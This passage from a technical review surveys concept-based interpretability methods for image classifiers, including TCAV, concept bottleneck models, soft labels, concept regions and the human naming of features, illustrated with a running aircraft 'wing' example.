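| Difference between the means | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| Vector v | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Condition for "wing" | 0.8a + 0.6b > 4.7 | 0.8a − 0.6b > −0.1 |
| Blended wing body at (3, 5) | 5.4, wing | −0.6, not wing |
| S(x) for the five airliners | 2.2, 2.0, 2.6, 3.4, −1.0 | 1.0, −0.4, −1.0, −0.2, −2.2 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.28, and their TCAV scores lead to opposite conclusions. Both vectors are valid, but they describe different contrasts. The first describes how pictures of wings differ from pictures in general, so it includes the metal tubes that usually appear with wings. The second describes how wings differ from the rest of an airplane, so it subtracts the tubes. Kim and colleagues deliberately use such contrasts in *relative CAVs*, for example by training "striped" against dotted and meshed textures. A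 user testing whether the network distinguishes wings from fuselages should choose fuselages as negatives.

Nicolson and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the negatives were random skin images, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the expert-labelled negatives, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often had the most similar vectors. Nicolson and colleagues suspected this was because the opposites shared negatives, and concluded that neither set of vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

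Concepts can also become mixed because they occur together in the network's training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class wasn't defined by colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. If engines nearly always appear with wings, "engine" could get a high score for "airliner" in the same way.

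### Why classifier accuracy is weak evidence

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that testing a vector's classifier on new images is not enough to validate the vector. The researchers trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the vectors capture the concepts. The layer has far more activations than there were images, and in such a space a flat surface can separate almost any two sets that small. Average accuracy on new images was 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

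They then collected images that a classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the object, and trained a second classifier with these false positives as its examples of the object. The second "horse" classifier, for instance, learned only from pictures labelled as having no horse. The second classifiers still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74 percent, and their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to the originals. By comparison, the similarity between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

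The 0.62 is partly due to the researchers using the first vector to select the false positives. Some of these images may also have contained something that looked like the object, or the object itself without a label. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of a typical vector comes from the surroundings. It does show that a classifier can be fairly accurate without being trained on any labelled examples of its concept, so 81 percent accuracy for "wing" would not prove that the vector represents wings.

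The best direction for separating images can also differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose bright sky raises two activations equally, while a wing raises only the first. To cancel out the sky, a classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, so its vector points along (1, −1). Adding a wing moves the activations along (1, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.71, and TCAV, which uses the classifier's vector, would test the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls signals like the sky distractors and proposes pattern-based vectors, which follow the change in the activations. The difference between the means is one such vector, and here it would point along (1, 0) if both sets of pictures had equally bright skies.

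### How stable the vectors are

Even with the same kind of negatives, the vector changes with the random images the user draws. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the vector's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images. Their experiments confirmed this for several convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

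TCAV scores often don't stabilize in the same way. If, out of 100 photographs of airliners, 50 have a clearly positive S(x), 30 a clearly negative one, and 20 a value almost exactly zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of all 20 together. The score could then be 0.5 in one run and 0.7 in the next, however many random images each run uses. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of many runs of modest size, and using one large set of random images only when the vector itself has to be stable. But using more images doesn't remove the dependence on the kind of negatives. In the two-activation example, the vectors would still stabilize at different values, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6).

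This would also explain why the result doesn't contradict the average similarity of 0.08 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between vectors from ADE20K and Pascal. Wenkmann and Garreau drew repeatedly from one collection of images, while Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from two different collections.

The training algorithm can matter too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when one flat surface separates the training images perfectly, many others do too, and different algorithms produce noticeably different ones. Wenkmann and Garreau found very similar vectors across methods, but in their main analysis they penalized large weights, which leaves only one solution. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no such penalty.

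The choice of layer can change the conclusion about whether a concept influences a class. Nicolson and colleagues could detect "striped" with over 96 percent accuracy in every layer they tested in a ResNet-50. But when they used TCAV, stripes appeared to raise the model's score for "tiger" in a late layer and to make no difference in earlier ones. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts, the direction of the influence was the same in most layers, but in 14 percent of cases at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

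TCAV normally gives each unit a separate weight at each position in the image, so its vectors can depend on where the concept appears, whereas Net2Vec uses one weight per unit everywhere. When Nicolson and colleagues used pictures with stripes only in the middle or only at the edges, the vectors depended mainly on those regions. If most of the wing photographs came from window seats on the same side of the cabin, the vector might represent "wing on the left". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors represented their concepts better when the method, like Net2Vec, used the same weights at every position and was trained with information about where the concept was in each image.

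Directions learned without concept labels can vary even more. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and found an average similarity of 0.16 between their dictionaries, the sets of directions they learned. But the directions with the highest "energy", roughly those the autoencoders used most, were almost identical across seeds. A high-energy direction that matched "wing" would probably reappear in another run, while a match with a rarely used direction might depend on the seed.

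## Giving a concept a graded boundary

A flat surface in activation space puts every picture on one side or the other, so a blended wing body can count as "wing" just as fully as an airliner's wing. Several methods replace this yes or no with a number between 0 and 1, but a middle value such as 0.5 can have two causes, which the number doesn't distinguish. If a hangar door hides the place where the wing would be, the viewer is uncertain about what the picture shows, and the user should get a photograph from another angle. If a winglet or a fairing is in plain view and people still disagree about whether it belongs to the wing, the case is borderline, and the user should decide what "wing" has to cover, because another photograph won't help.

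### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that contain concept scores by design. One part of the network, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores. A second part, f, computes the class from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Researchers choose the concepts in advance and train g on images labelled with them, so they don't have to search for a matching feature afterwards. In an aircraft model, g might give "swept wing" a score of 0.9 and "propeller" a score of 0.1, and f would compute the aircraft family from such scores. A user can overwrite a wrong score, and f then recomputes the family.

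Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. The independent version trains f on the true concept labels. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. The joint version trains both at once to minimise

class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where a larger λ gives more weight to the concepts. The main test used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

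| Model | Errors on species | Errors on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear classifiers on its activations) |

The bottleneck made the network somewhat worse at naming birds but no worse on knee X-rays. The ten X-ray concepts were already graded, because radiologists had rated signs such as joint narrowing on ordered scales. A bottleneck can therefore learn degrees of a concept if its labels include them.

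Koh and colleagues replaced the bird labels with a majority vote per species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared these species labels with the labels of individual photographs and found that only 82 to 84 percent agreed, even among labels the annotators were sure of. The two typically differ when a concept is characteristic of the species but not visible in the photograph. A model that reported only what each photograph showed would disagree with about one species label in six. The bottleneck models disagreed with about one in thirty, so they probably inferred many concepts from the species instead of detecting them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already reported that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful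 in the image.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) defines the score from such a model as confidence that the concept is observed in the image, and notes that the training labels are usually yes or no. A score of 0.67 is therefore not a degree of membership. Lee and colleagues also describe the criticism that the model can learn to encode information besides the named concepts in its scores, because that information helps to predict the class. This is known as *concept leakage*.

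### Training on the share of "yes" votes

To make the score follow people's disagreement, researchers can train on soft labels. Suppose two of three annotators call a winglet part of the wing. The soft label q is 2/3, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where p is the network's score. The slope of L is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p equals q, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.67. A majority vote sets q to 1, which leaves only −ln p, and that keeps falling as p approaches 1.

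| Score p | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.01 |

Training on the three votes as separate examples has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the average of their losses is L(p). Replacing the votes with a single majority label, by contrast, discards the disagreement.

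Across a whole dataset the effect is less extreme. Suppose a different group of three people judges each of many similar winglets, and each person says "yes" with probability 2/3. The majority label will then be "yes" for about 20 winglets in 27, and a network that can't tell the winglets apart will learn to output about 0.74. With 15 people per picture, it would output about 0.91. Adding annotators therefore moves majority labels further from the true 2/3, even though it makes soft labels more accurate.

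Soft labels from three annotators are crude, because they can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a label of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.27. Where all the annotators agree, a soft label is the same as a hard one. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcastic text labelled by three people, all three agreed on 83.9 percent of the items. Soft labels for "wing" would also matter mostly at the edges.

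*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of votes, because lasting disagreement among experts often reflects the concept rather than a mistake. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a premise unstated, offers some evidence. A model trained with soft labels found 70.6 percent of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8 percent for a model trained without them. Annotators disagreed most on these cases. The result is preliminary and concerns text, and the two models also differed in their training objective.

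A soft label reflects both hidden wings and borderline ones but doesn't distinguish them. If two of three annotators label a winglet as wing, the winglet could be blurred or the annotators could use the word differently. An annotation form would have to ask separately whether the part is visible and whether it counts as wing.

### Correcting a model with uncertain answers

Most work on concept bottlenecks assumes that the person who corrects a score is certain and right. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that person is unsure or wrong.

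They first simulated the uncertainty by softening the correct answers, by an adjustable amount, for pictures made up of handwritten digits and for chest X-rays. Models trained on yes-or-no labels gained much less from being corrected with these softened answers, even when the softening was mild. Training on softened labels restored some of the benefit, though too much softening was harmful.

Next the researchers used the confidence ratings ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely") that CUB's original annotators had given. A correction has to be a number, so they had to choose one for "probably", and this choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide which options the doubt applied to. An annotator may hesitate between a dagger-like and a pointed beak while being sure that the beak isn't rounded. Accuracy could fall considerably when the researchers spread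 the doubt over all the beak shapes.

To avoid this guesswork, Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic. The user sees a picture and a group of options, such as possible wing colours, selects the plausible ones and drags a bar to set a probability for each. Eighty-nine people each labelled two birds on all 28 groups of concepts, which produced 4,984 graded answers. The models had misclassified about half of the pictures, so the task was harder than average.

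Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but on average people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Selecting only a few options saves effort, and people may round a likely option up to 100. The researchers measured accuracy against the average labels for each species, so someone who correctly described an unusual bird could be scored as inaccurate.

When used as corrections, some of these answers fixed wrong classifications, while others made right ones wrong. This happened even with a selection rule that approximated the best choice of which concept to correct next. Training models on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

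One likely reason is that a hesitant confirmation can weaken a correct score. Suppose a model gives "engines under the wing" 0.95, and a user who agrees but can see only one engine changes it to 0.7. The class predictor then has less evidence for the right answer. The usual procedure avoids this by ignoring hesitation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that it sets a corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the values the network normally produces.

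The graded answers also combine doubt about hidden features with doubt about borderline ones. The example screen shows a bird whose back is out of view, so nobody could know the back's colour. A beak can be in full view and still fall between dagger-like and pointed.

### Regions with curved boundaries

The methods so far build concepts into a network during training. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) instead works on a network that is already trained, and replaces TCAV's flat surface with a curved one. Its example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Flat surfaces may separate the four animals from one another even when no single flat surface separates the striped tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

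Their method uses a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when two activation vectors are close together and small when they are far apart. For N pictures with the concept, whose activations are p₁ to p_N, and N without it, q₁ to q_N, the *concept density* at a point h is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, p_n) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, q_n)

A hypothetical layer has a single activation and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two pictures' activations. A picture of a bird's wing has the activation 0, a picture of an airplane's wing has 6, and two pictures without wings both have 3.

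| Activation of a new picture | Average closeness to wings | Average closeness to non-wings | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The density is high around both kinds of wing and falls off gradually between them. An extreme activation of 60 no longer counts as an especially good wing, which it could with a flat surface. But the density is zero both for a picture halfway between the groups and for one that resembles nothing in either group. Telling a borderline case from an unfamiliar one requires keeping the two averages separate. Even then, the density isn't a degree of membership, because it depends on the kernel's width and on which pictures the user collected.

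Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region with a support vector classifier, because computing the density takes longer the more examples there are. The classifier makes a similar division using only some of the examples. Its output is 1 or 0, so a winglet is either inside the region or outside it, with no degrees in between. They use the density only to find out which pixels matter for the concept.

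Their TCAR score for a class is the share of the class's pictures that fall inside the region. They checked how closely TCAR and TCAV scores followed the share of pictures that humans had labeled as showing each concept.

| Dataset | Correlation with TCAR | Correlation with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 | 0.52 |

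TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings. However, the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often a concept appears in a class, while TCAV measures how the concept affects the class score. The bird labels also came from Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which marks a concept as present in every picture of a species or in none. The correlation of 0.86 therefore shows that curved regions find concepts better, but not that they reproduce degrees of membership.

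### Concepts as distributions

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept two numbers, a probability and an uncertainty. For every image and concept, their network, ProbCBM, predicts a bell-shaped distribution over points z, with a mean μ and a list of variances σ. Training also places two fixed points, called anchors, one for "present" (z⁺) and one for "absent" (z⁻). The probability that the concept is present depends on which anchor is closer:

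P(present | z) = s(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here, s is the sigmoid function and a is a positive number learned in training. The network averages this probability over points drawn from the distribution. The uncertainty is the geometric mean of the variances, so it measures how spread out the distribution is.

In principle, the two numbers can separate a hidden wing from a borderline one. With one dimension, anchors at 1 and −1, and a equal to 2, an ideal model might produce these values:

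| Picture | Mean | Spread | Probability of "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing in clear view | 0.9 | Small | 0.97 |
| Winglet that divides people two to one | 0.17 | Small | 0.66 |
| Wing behind a hangar door | 0 | Large | 0.50 |

Training doesn't push the model towards the second row, though. Kim, Jung and colleagues used yes-or-no labels that were the same for every picture of a species, so the network got no information about which cases people disagree about.

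The tests of ProbCBM concern missing evidence. When the researchers covered a square in the middle of each bird photograph, uncertainty rose in a larger share of the pictures for ProbCBM than for the other methods they tried. ProbCBM placed two birds with hidden legs between the anchors for "buff-coloured legs" and gave them wide distributions. The pictures don't show the legs, but the concept itself has only one meaning here, though the researchers call such cases ambiguous. A picture of a deer without horns or spots also had high uncertainty for both concepts, and some of it came from the training labels, which gave horns and spots to every deer.

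The extra information did not reduce accuracy. ProbCBM named 68.0 percent of the species correctly, compared with 67.0 percent for an ordinary bottleneck, and the two predicted concepts equally well. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first also raised accuracy faster than correcting them in random order.

Later tests found weaknesses in ProbCBM. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a few pictures in which a concept is unclear but ProbCBM's uncertainty is low, though the paper proposes a rival method. The rival method measures uncertainty as c(1 − c), where c is the concept score. This value is highest when c is 0.5, whatever the cause, so it can't distinguish hidden wings from borderline ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting ProbCBM helped little with concepts the model could not recognise, because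 their two anchors were nearly identical and replacing one with the other changed almost nothing.

More recent versions mostly deal with unreliable labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the reliability of labels written by a language model and account for it in training. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) aims to separate uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the data. This does not distinguish hidden features from borderline ones, because a hidden wing and a disputed winglet could both count as uncertainty inherent in the data. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still has a model label each concept as present or absent, which leaves no room for borderline cases.

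ProbCBM's distribution describes one picture, whereas Shaikh and colleagues gave the concept itself a distribution, which is closer to modelling vagueness. Their Conceptual VAE learns a bell curve for "red" along a colour dimension and predicts another for each image. It then chooses the colour name whose curve is closest to the image's by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Even in a clear picture, a shade between red and orange can lie on the slopes of both colours' curves. But the model has learned only from simple coloured shapes, with the dimensions specified in advance, and a wing root has no obvious dimension to specify.

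### Whether networks follow human typicality

All of these methods add degrees of membership from outside the network. An ordinary network might already have them, if its activations placed typical wings near the centre of a group and doubtful ones near the edge. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) gives a reason to expect this. In the simplified networks it analyses, learning creates an internal axis for each distinction between categories, and an object's position on the axis corresponds to its typicality.

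Most of the evidence from real image networks concerns similarity. Researchers ask people how alike two objects are, compute the distance between the network's activations for those objects, and compare the two sets of numbers. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) reviews this work and reports that activations explain about 20 to 60 percent of the variation in human judgments, and that early studies also predicted typicality ratings.

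The fit improves when researchers discard units that don't help. For pictures of animals, an earlier study raised the explained variation from 61 to 75 percent by keeping only a fifth of the units in a late layer. Bavaresco and colleagues applied this pruning to animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture and means of transport, and found that each category required a different part of the activation space. Within a category, the units that best predicted judgments about very similar objects differed from those for dissimilar ones. This makes it hard to read degrees of "wing" from a single direction, because the units that rank one airliner's wing against another may not be the ones that relate an airliner's wing to a helicopter's rotor.

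Similarity is only an indirect test of typicality. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) computed how close each object was to the average of its category and compared this with published typicality ratings. The median correlation over nine categories was only 0.55, even though the object vectors came from human judgments, not a network. A correlation of 0.5 between a network's activations and typicality ratings for wings would therefore not clearly be a failure.

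Typicality also differs from membership. A researcher could test the two separately by showing people pictures that range from fuselages through blended wing bodies to ordinary wings, and plotting a feature's activation against how typical a wing people find each one. If the feature follows typicality, its activation should keep rising up to the best examples. If it follows membership, then on Hampton's account its activation should rise steeply where people disagree about whether the picture shows a wing, and level off once everyone agrees that it does.

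## Naming extracted features by hand

The methods so far begin with a concept such as "wing" and either search a network for it or build it in. Researchers can also extract features first and then ask a person what each one responds to. The person isn't limited to a prepared list of concepts. In InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, the listed concept that best correlated with one early unit was "cat". *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that when researchers looked at the unit themselves, it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. A person could also name a feature for the junction of wing and fuselage, although no dataset has a label for it. But the name will depend on which pictures the person sees and which words come to mind.

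### From examples to a name

To name one feature of an aircraft classifier, a researcher can rank a large set of photographs by the feature's activation and collect those with the strongest activation, along with some from the middle and bottom of the range. The activation maps then show whether the feature is active on the wing, the engine below it or the sky behind it. If most of the maps with strong activation cover wings, "wing" is a reasonable first guess.

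Next, the researcher looks for counterexamples. The name is too broad if some clear photographs of wings leave the feature inactive, and too narrow or wrong if pictures without wings activate it. Useful test pictures include birds' wings, tail fins and Räz's shiny tubes. The researcher then accepts the name, revises it or leaves the feature unnamed. People who aren't allowed to leave features unnamed will give names to noise as well.

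Synthesised images can supplement the photographs. In *feature visualisation*, another name for activation maximisation, a program changes an image x, often random noise at first, in small steps that raise the feature's activation a(x):

x_new = x + ε ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) lists how quickly the activation rises with each pixel, and ε sets the size of the step. After many steps, the image contains patterns that strongly excite the feature. These patterns can separate things that always occur together in photographs. If every wing in the collection has an engine under it, the photographs can't show which of the two the feature responds to, but the steps push the image toward an engine only if an engine raises the activation.

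*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats such images as causal evidence. Freiesleben and König's objection that the result depends on the starting image still applies to any single picture. One response is to produce several pictures, adding a term that rewards differences between them. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of a few units in InceptionV1, did this and got curves every time. For another unit in the same network, Olah and colleagues found cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, so no single name would fit.

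Some researchers use a feature's visualisation as its label. *Visualizing Weights* compares feature visualisations to "automatic variable names for neurons". With a picture, researchers avoid committing to a word too early, but someone who wants to know whether the network has a feature for "wing" still has to interpret the picture.

### ACE: grouping pieces of images

A method has to select candidate features before anyone can name them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for candidates among pieces of images. A fast segmentation program cuts each of 50 photographs of one class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, for a total of 145 pieces per photograph and 7,250 per class. Some pieces are large enough to show an object, and others only a part or a texture. ACE stretches each piece to the network's input size,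 runs it through the network and groups pieces with similar activations. It then discards the pieces furthest from the centre of each group and ranks the groups by TCAV score.

For airliners, one group might contain wings, another engines and a third sky. Discarding outliers is meant to remove stray pieces, such as grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. But this is risky with a vague concept, because a winglet or a piece of fairing could also lie far from the centre of a group of wings and be discarded. The person naming the group would then see only clear wings, with no borderline cases to show how far the group extends.

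ACE doesn't name its groups, and Ghorbani and colleagues call the names in their own examples a "subjective interpretation". Their two tests showed that people can see that images belong together and still disagree on what they have in common. In the first, 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent with groups that people had labelled by hand. In the second, 30 people described groups in one word. On average, only 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

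### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each piece of an image into exactly one group, although a piece may show both a wing and an engine. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this restriction with non-negative matrix factorisation. They take random crops from images that the network assigns to one class, record the crops' activations in a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit, and approximate it as

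A ≈ U Wᵀ

by minimising ½‖A − U Wᵀ‖², with no negative numbers allowed in U or W. Each column of W is a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the amounts of these directions in one crop.

In a layer with three units, two of the directions might be (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). A crop with the amounts 2 and 1 then has the activations

2 × (3, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) = (6, 2, 3)

If the first direction corresponds to wings and the second to engines, the crop contains both. Because the amounts can't be negative, CRAFT can represent an airplane as wing plus fuselage, but not a wing as an airplane minus its fuselage. This constraint tends to make the directions easier to understand.

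Nothing in U or W indicates that the first direction means "wing", so a person has to work this out from the crops that contain the most of that direction. Fel and colleagues write that the concepts for "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a direction makes no sense to the person, CRAFT can take the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation on their activations in an earlier layer. The person also has to judge when to stop dividing.

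Fel and colleagues also used an odd-one-out test, with five crops from the same class. Machine-learning experts found the odd one 70 percent of the time and other people 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. After a further division, the experts scored 75 percent and the others 67 percent, though the experts' gain could be due to chance. These scores are much lower than those for ACE, but the two tests used different images and participants.

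A more practical test is whether the extracted concepts help people predict the network's answers on new images. For a network that confused huskies with wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for ACE's and 62 percent without explanations. For two kinds of fox, people were right 52 percent of the time with CRAFT's explanations and 60 percent without any, so concepts that look meaningful don't always help people understand the network.

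### Five people name the same features

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, tested how closely people agree when they name features independently. The bird species classifier they used had 4,096 units in the layer of interest, too many to inspect, so for each of 12 species they trained a small extra network that reproduced the classifier's score from only five features, with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90 percent of the positive evidence for the species. This left one to three activation maps for a typical photograph and 1,502 in total.

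Five annotators saw all the maps for a species together, without being told which feature had produced which map. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups and set aside maps they couldn't interpret. For most species, they left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the maps unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear part of the background, while others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which maps to leave unnamed. Most often all five named a map, and the next most common outcome was that none did.

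Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two people's groups by matching the groups that shared the most maps. Suppose Anna sorts 100 maps into 60 called "wing" and 40 called "eye". Ben splits Anna's "wing" group into 35 maps called "open wing" and 25 called "closed wing", but keeps her "eye" group the same. If each group can match only one other, the best matching covers 35 + 40 = 75 maps, so the agreement is 0.75. If a group can match several others, the matching covers all 100 maps, so the agreement is 1. In the actual study, the average agreement was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 when a group could match several others.

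The names agreed less well than the groups. Of the maps in groups matched one to one, 57 percent had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The figure rose to 98 percent when names also counted as matching if one included the other, as "wing" includes "open wing". The table shows how much this varied between species.

| Species | Groups, one to one | Groups, one to several | Equivalent names | Equivalent or inclusive names |
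|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Laysan albatross | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Mallard | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Green jay | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| All 12 species | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

In one comparison, the groups that one person called "open wing" and "body" both matched the group another person called "wing". Some people also used "wing and eye" for maps that covered the eye and part of the wing, and the inclusion rule counts this as compatible with "wing". Yet an "open wing" feature should respond weakly to a perched bird, a "wing" feature should respond strongly to it, and a "wing and eye" feature might also respond to a bird whose wings are hidden. The 98 percent figure shows that the names rarely contradicted each other, but it doesn't show that they were interchangeable.

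Part of the disagreement came from annotators' habits. Some may have named only the brightest spot on a map, and others everything the map highlighted. This resembles the disagreement over where a wing's mask should end, except that here people chose words instead of drawing outlines.

Some of the agreement on groups may also come from the size of the groups, which the scores don't correct for. One annotator's only explanation for 88 percent of the photographs of black-capped vireos was "eye". If two people each put 90 percent of the maps into one large group, their groups must share at least 80 percent of the maps, even if both people sorted at random.

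The names also matched the features only loosely. On average, about two thirds of the maps with the same name came from the same feature, but only about half of the maps from one feature had the same name. Giving each feature its most common name would therefore have mislabeled about half of the named maps, though some of the errors would have been minor, such as calling an open wing a closed one.

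### Names from crowd workers

Researchers can collect a wider range of words from many workers than from five. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name areas of images instead of network features. The areas came from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for the network's prediction on one picture. Workers drew boxes around the objects in these areas and described them in single words, such as "cross" for an object and "blue" for its colour. A program then corrected the spelling, merged similar words and tested which words were associated with which predictions.

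For an aircraft classifier, this might show that the network tends to predict "glider" when it relies on areas that people call "wing". The method matches concepts to predictions without identifying the features in between, such as one that responds to wings. It therefore suits someone checking a classifier for unwanted behavior better than someone trying to understand how the classifier works.

Balayn and colleagues compared the workers' results with those from their own careful annotations. At the finest level of detail, only 48 percent of the workers' concepts matched one of the researchers' concepts, and the workers' results included 61 percent of the researchers' concepts. The researchers attribute most of the gap to wording, because workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The workers were sometimes more precise and distinguished a shark's "caudal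 fin" from its "dorsal fin", where the researchers had only "fin".

Merging the words also caused errors. The program grouped words without using their pictures, so it put a lobster's "antenna" with network equipment. For aircraft, it would have to either keep "aileron", a movable surface at the back of a wing, as a separate concept or merge it with "wing". This step could erase boundaries that the workers had drawn.

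### How researchers supported the label "curve detector"

Most of this work stops once people agree on a name. Olah and colleagues went further and offered seven arguments for calling a family of units in InceptionV1 "curve detectors". Each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation.

Four of the arguments concern what activates the units. Feature visualisation produces curves, and the photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of curves also activate it, but straight lines and sharp corners activate it only weakly. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually became inactive and the unit for the next orientation became active.

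The other three arguments concern the connections between units. Each curve detector receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the shape of the curve. Later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This last argument is particularly strong, because they could not have rebuilt the unit from a name that was merely plausible.

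*Curve Detectors* adds a blind test to guard against wishful interpretation. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve" without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. The images came from all levels of activation. The categories separated well by activation, and imperfect curves, which were too flat, interrupted or slightly turned, tended to produce weaker activations than good ones. The unit's response therefore weakens as curves become less typical, which images with strong activations alone could not have shown.

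Not all of this transfers easily to "wing". Two numbers, orientation and radius, describe a simple curve, so a program can draw every combination. A wing's appearance depends on its shape, the viewing angle, the lighting and the rest of the airplane. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods take much more effort for complex features. For a unit that detects dog heads, they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles. With a model of an airliner, a researcher could also remove the wings and check whether the activation falls.

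### What it costs

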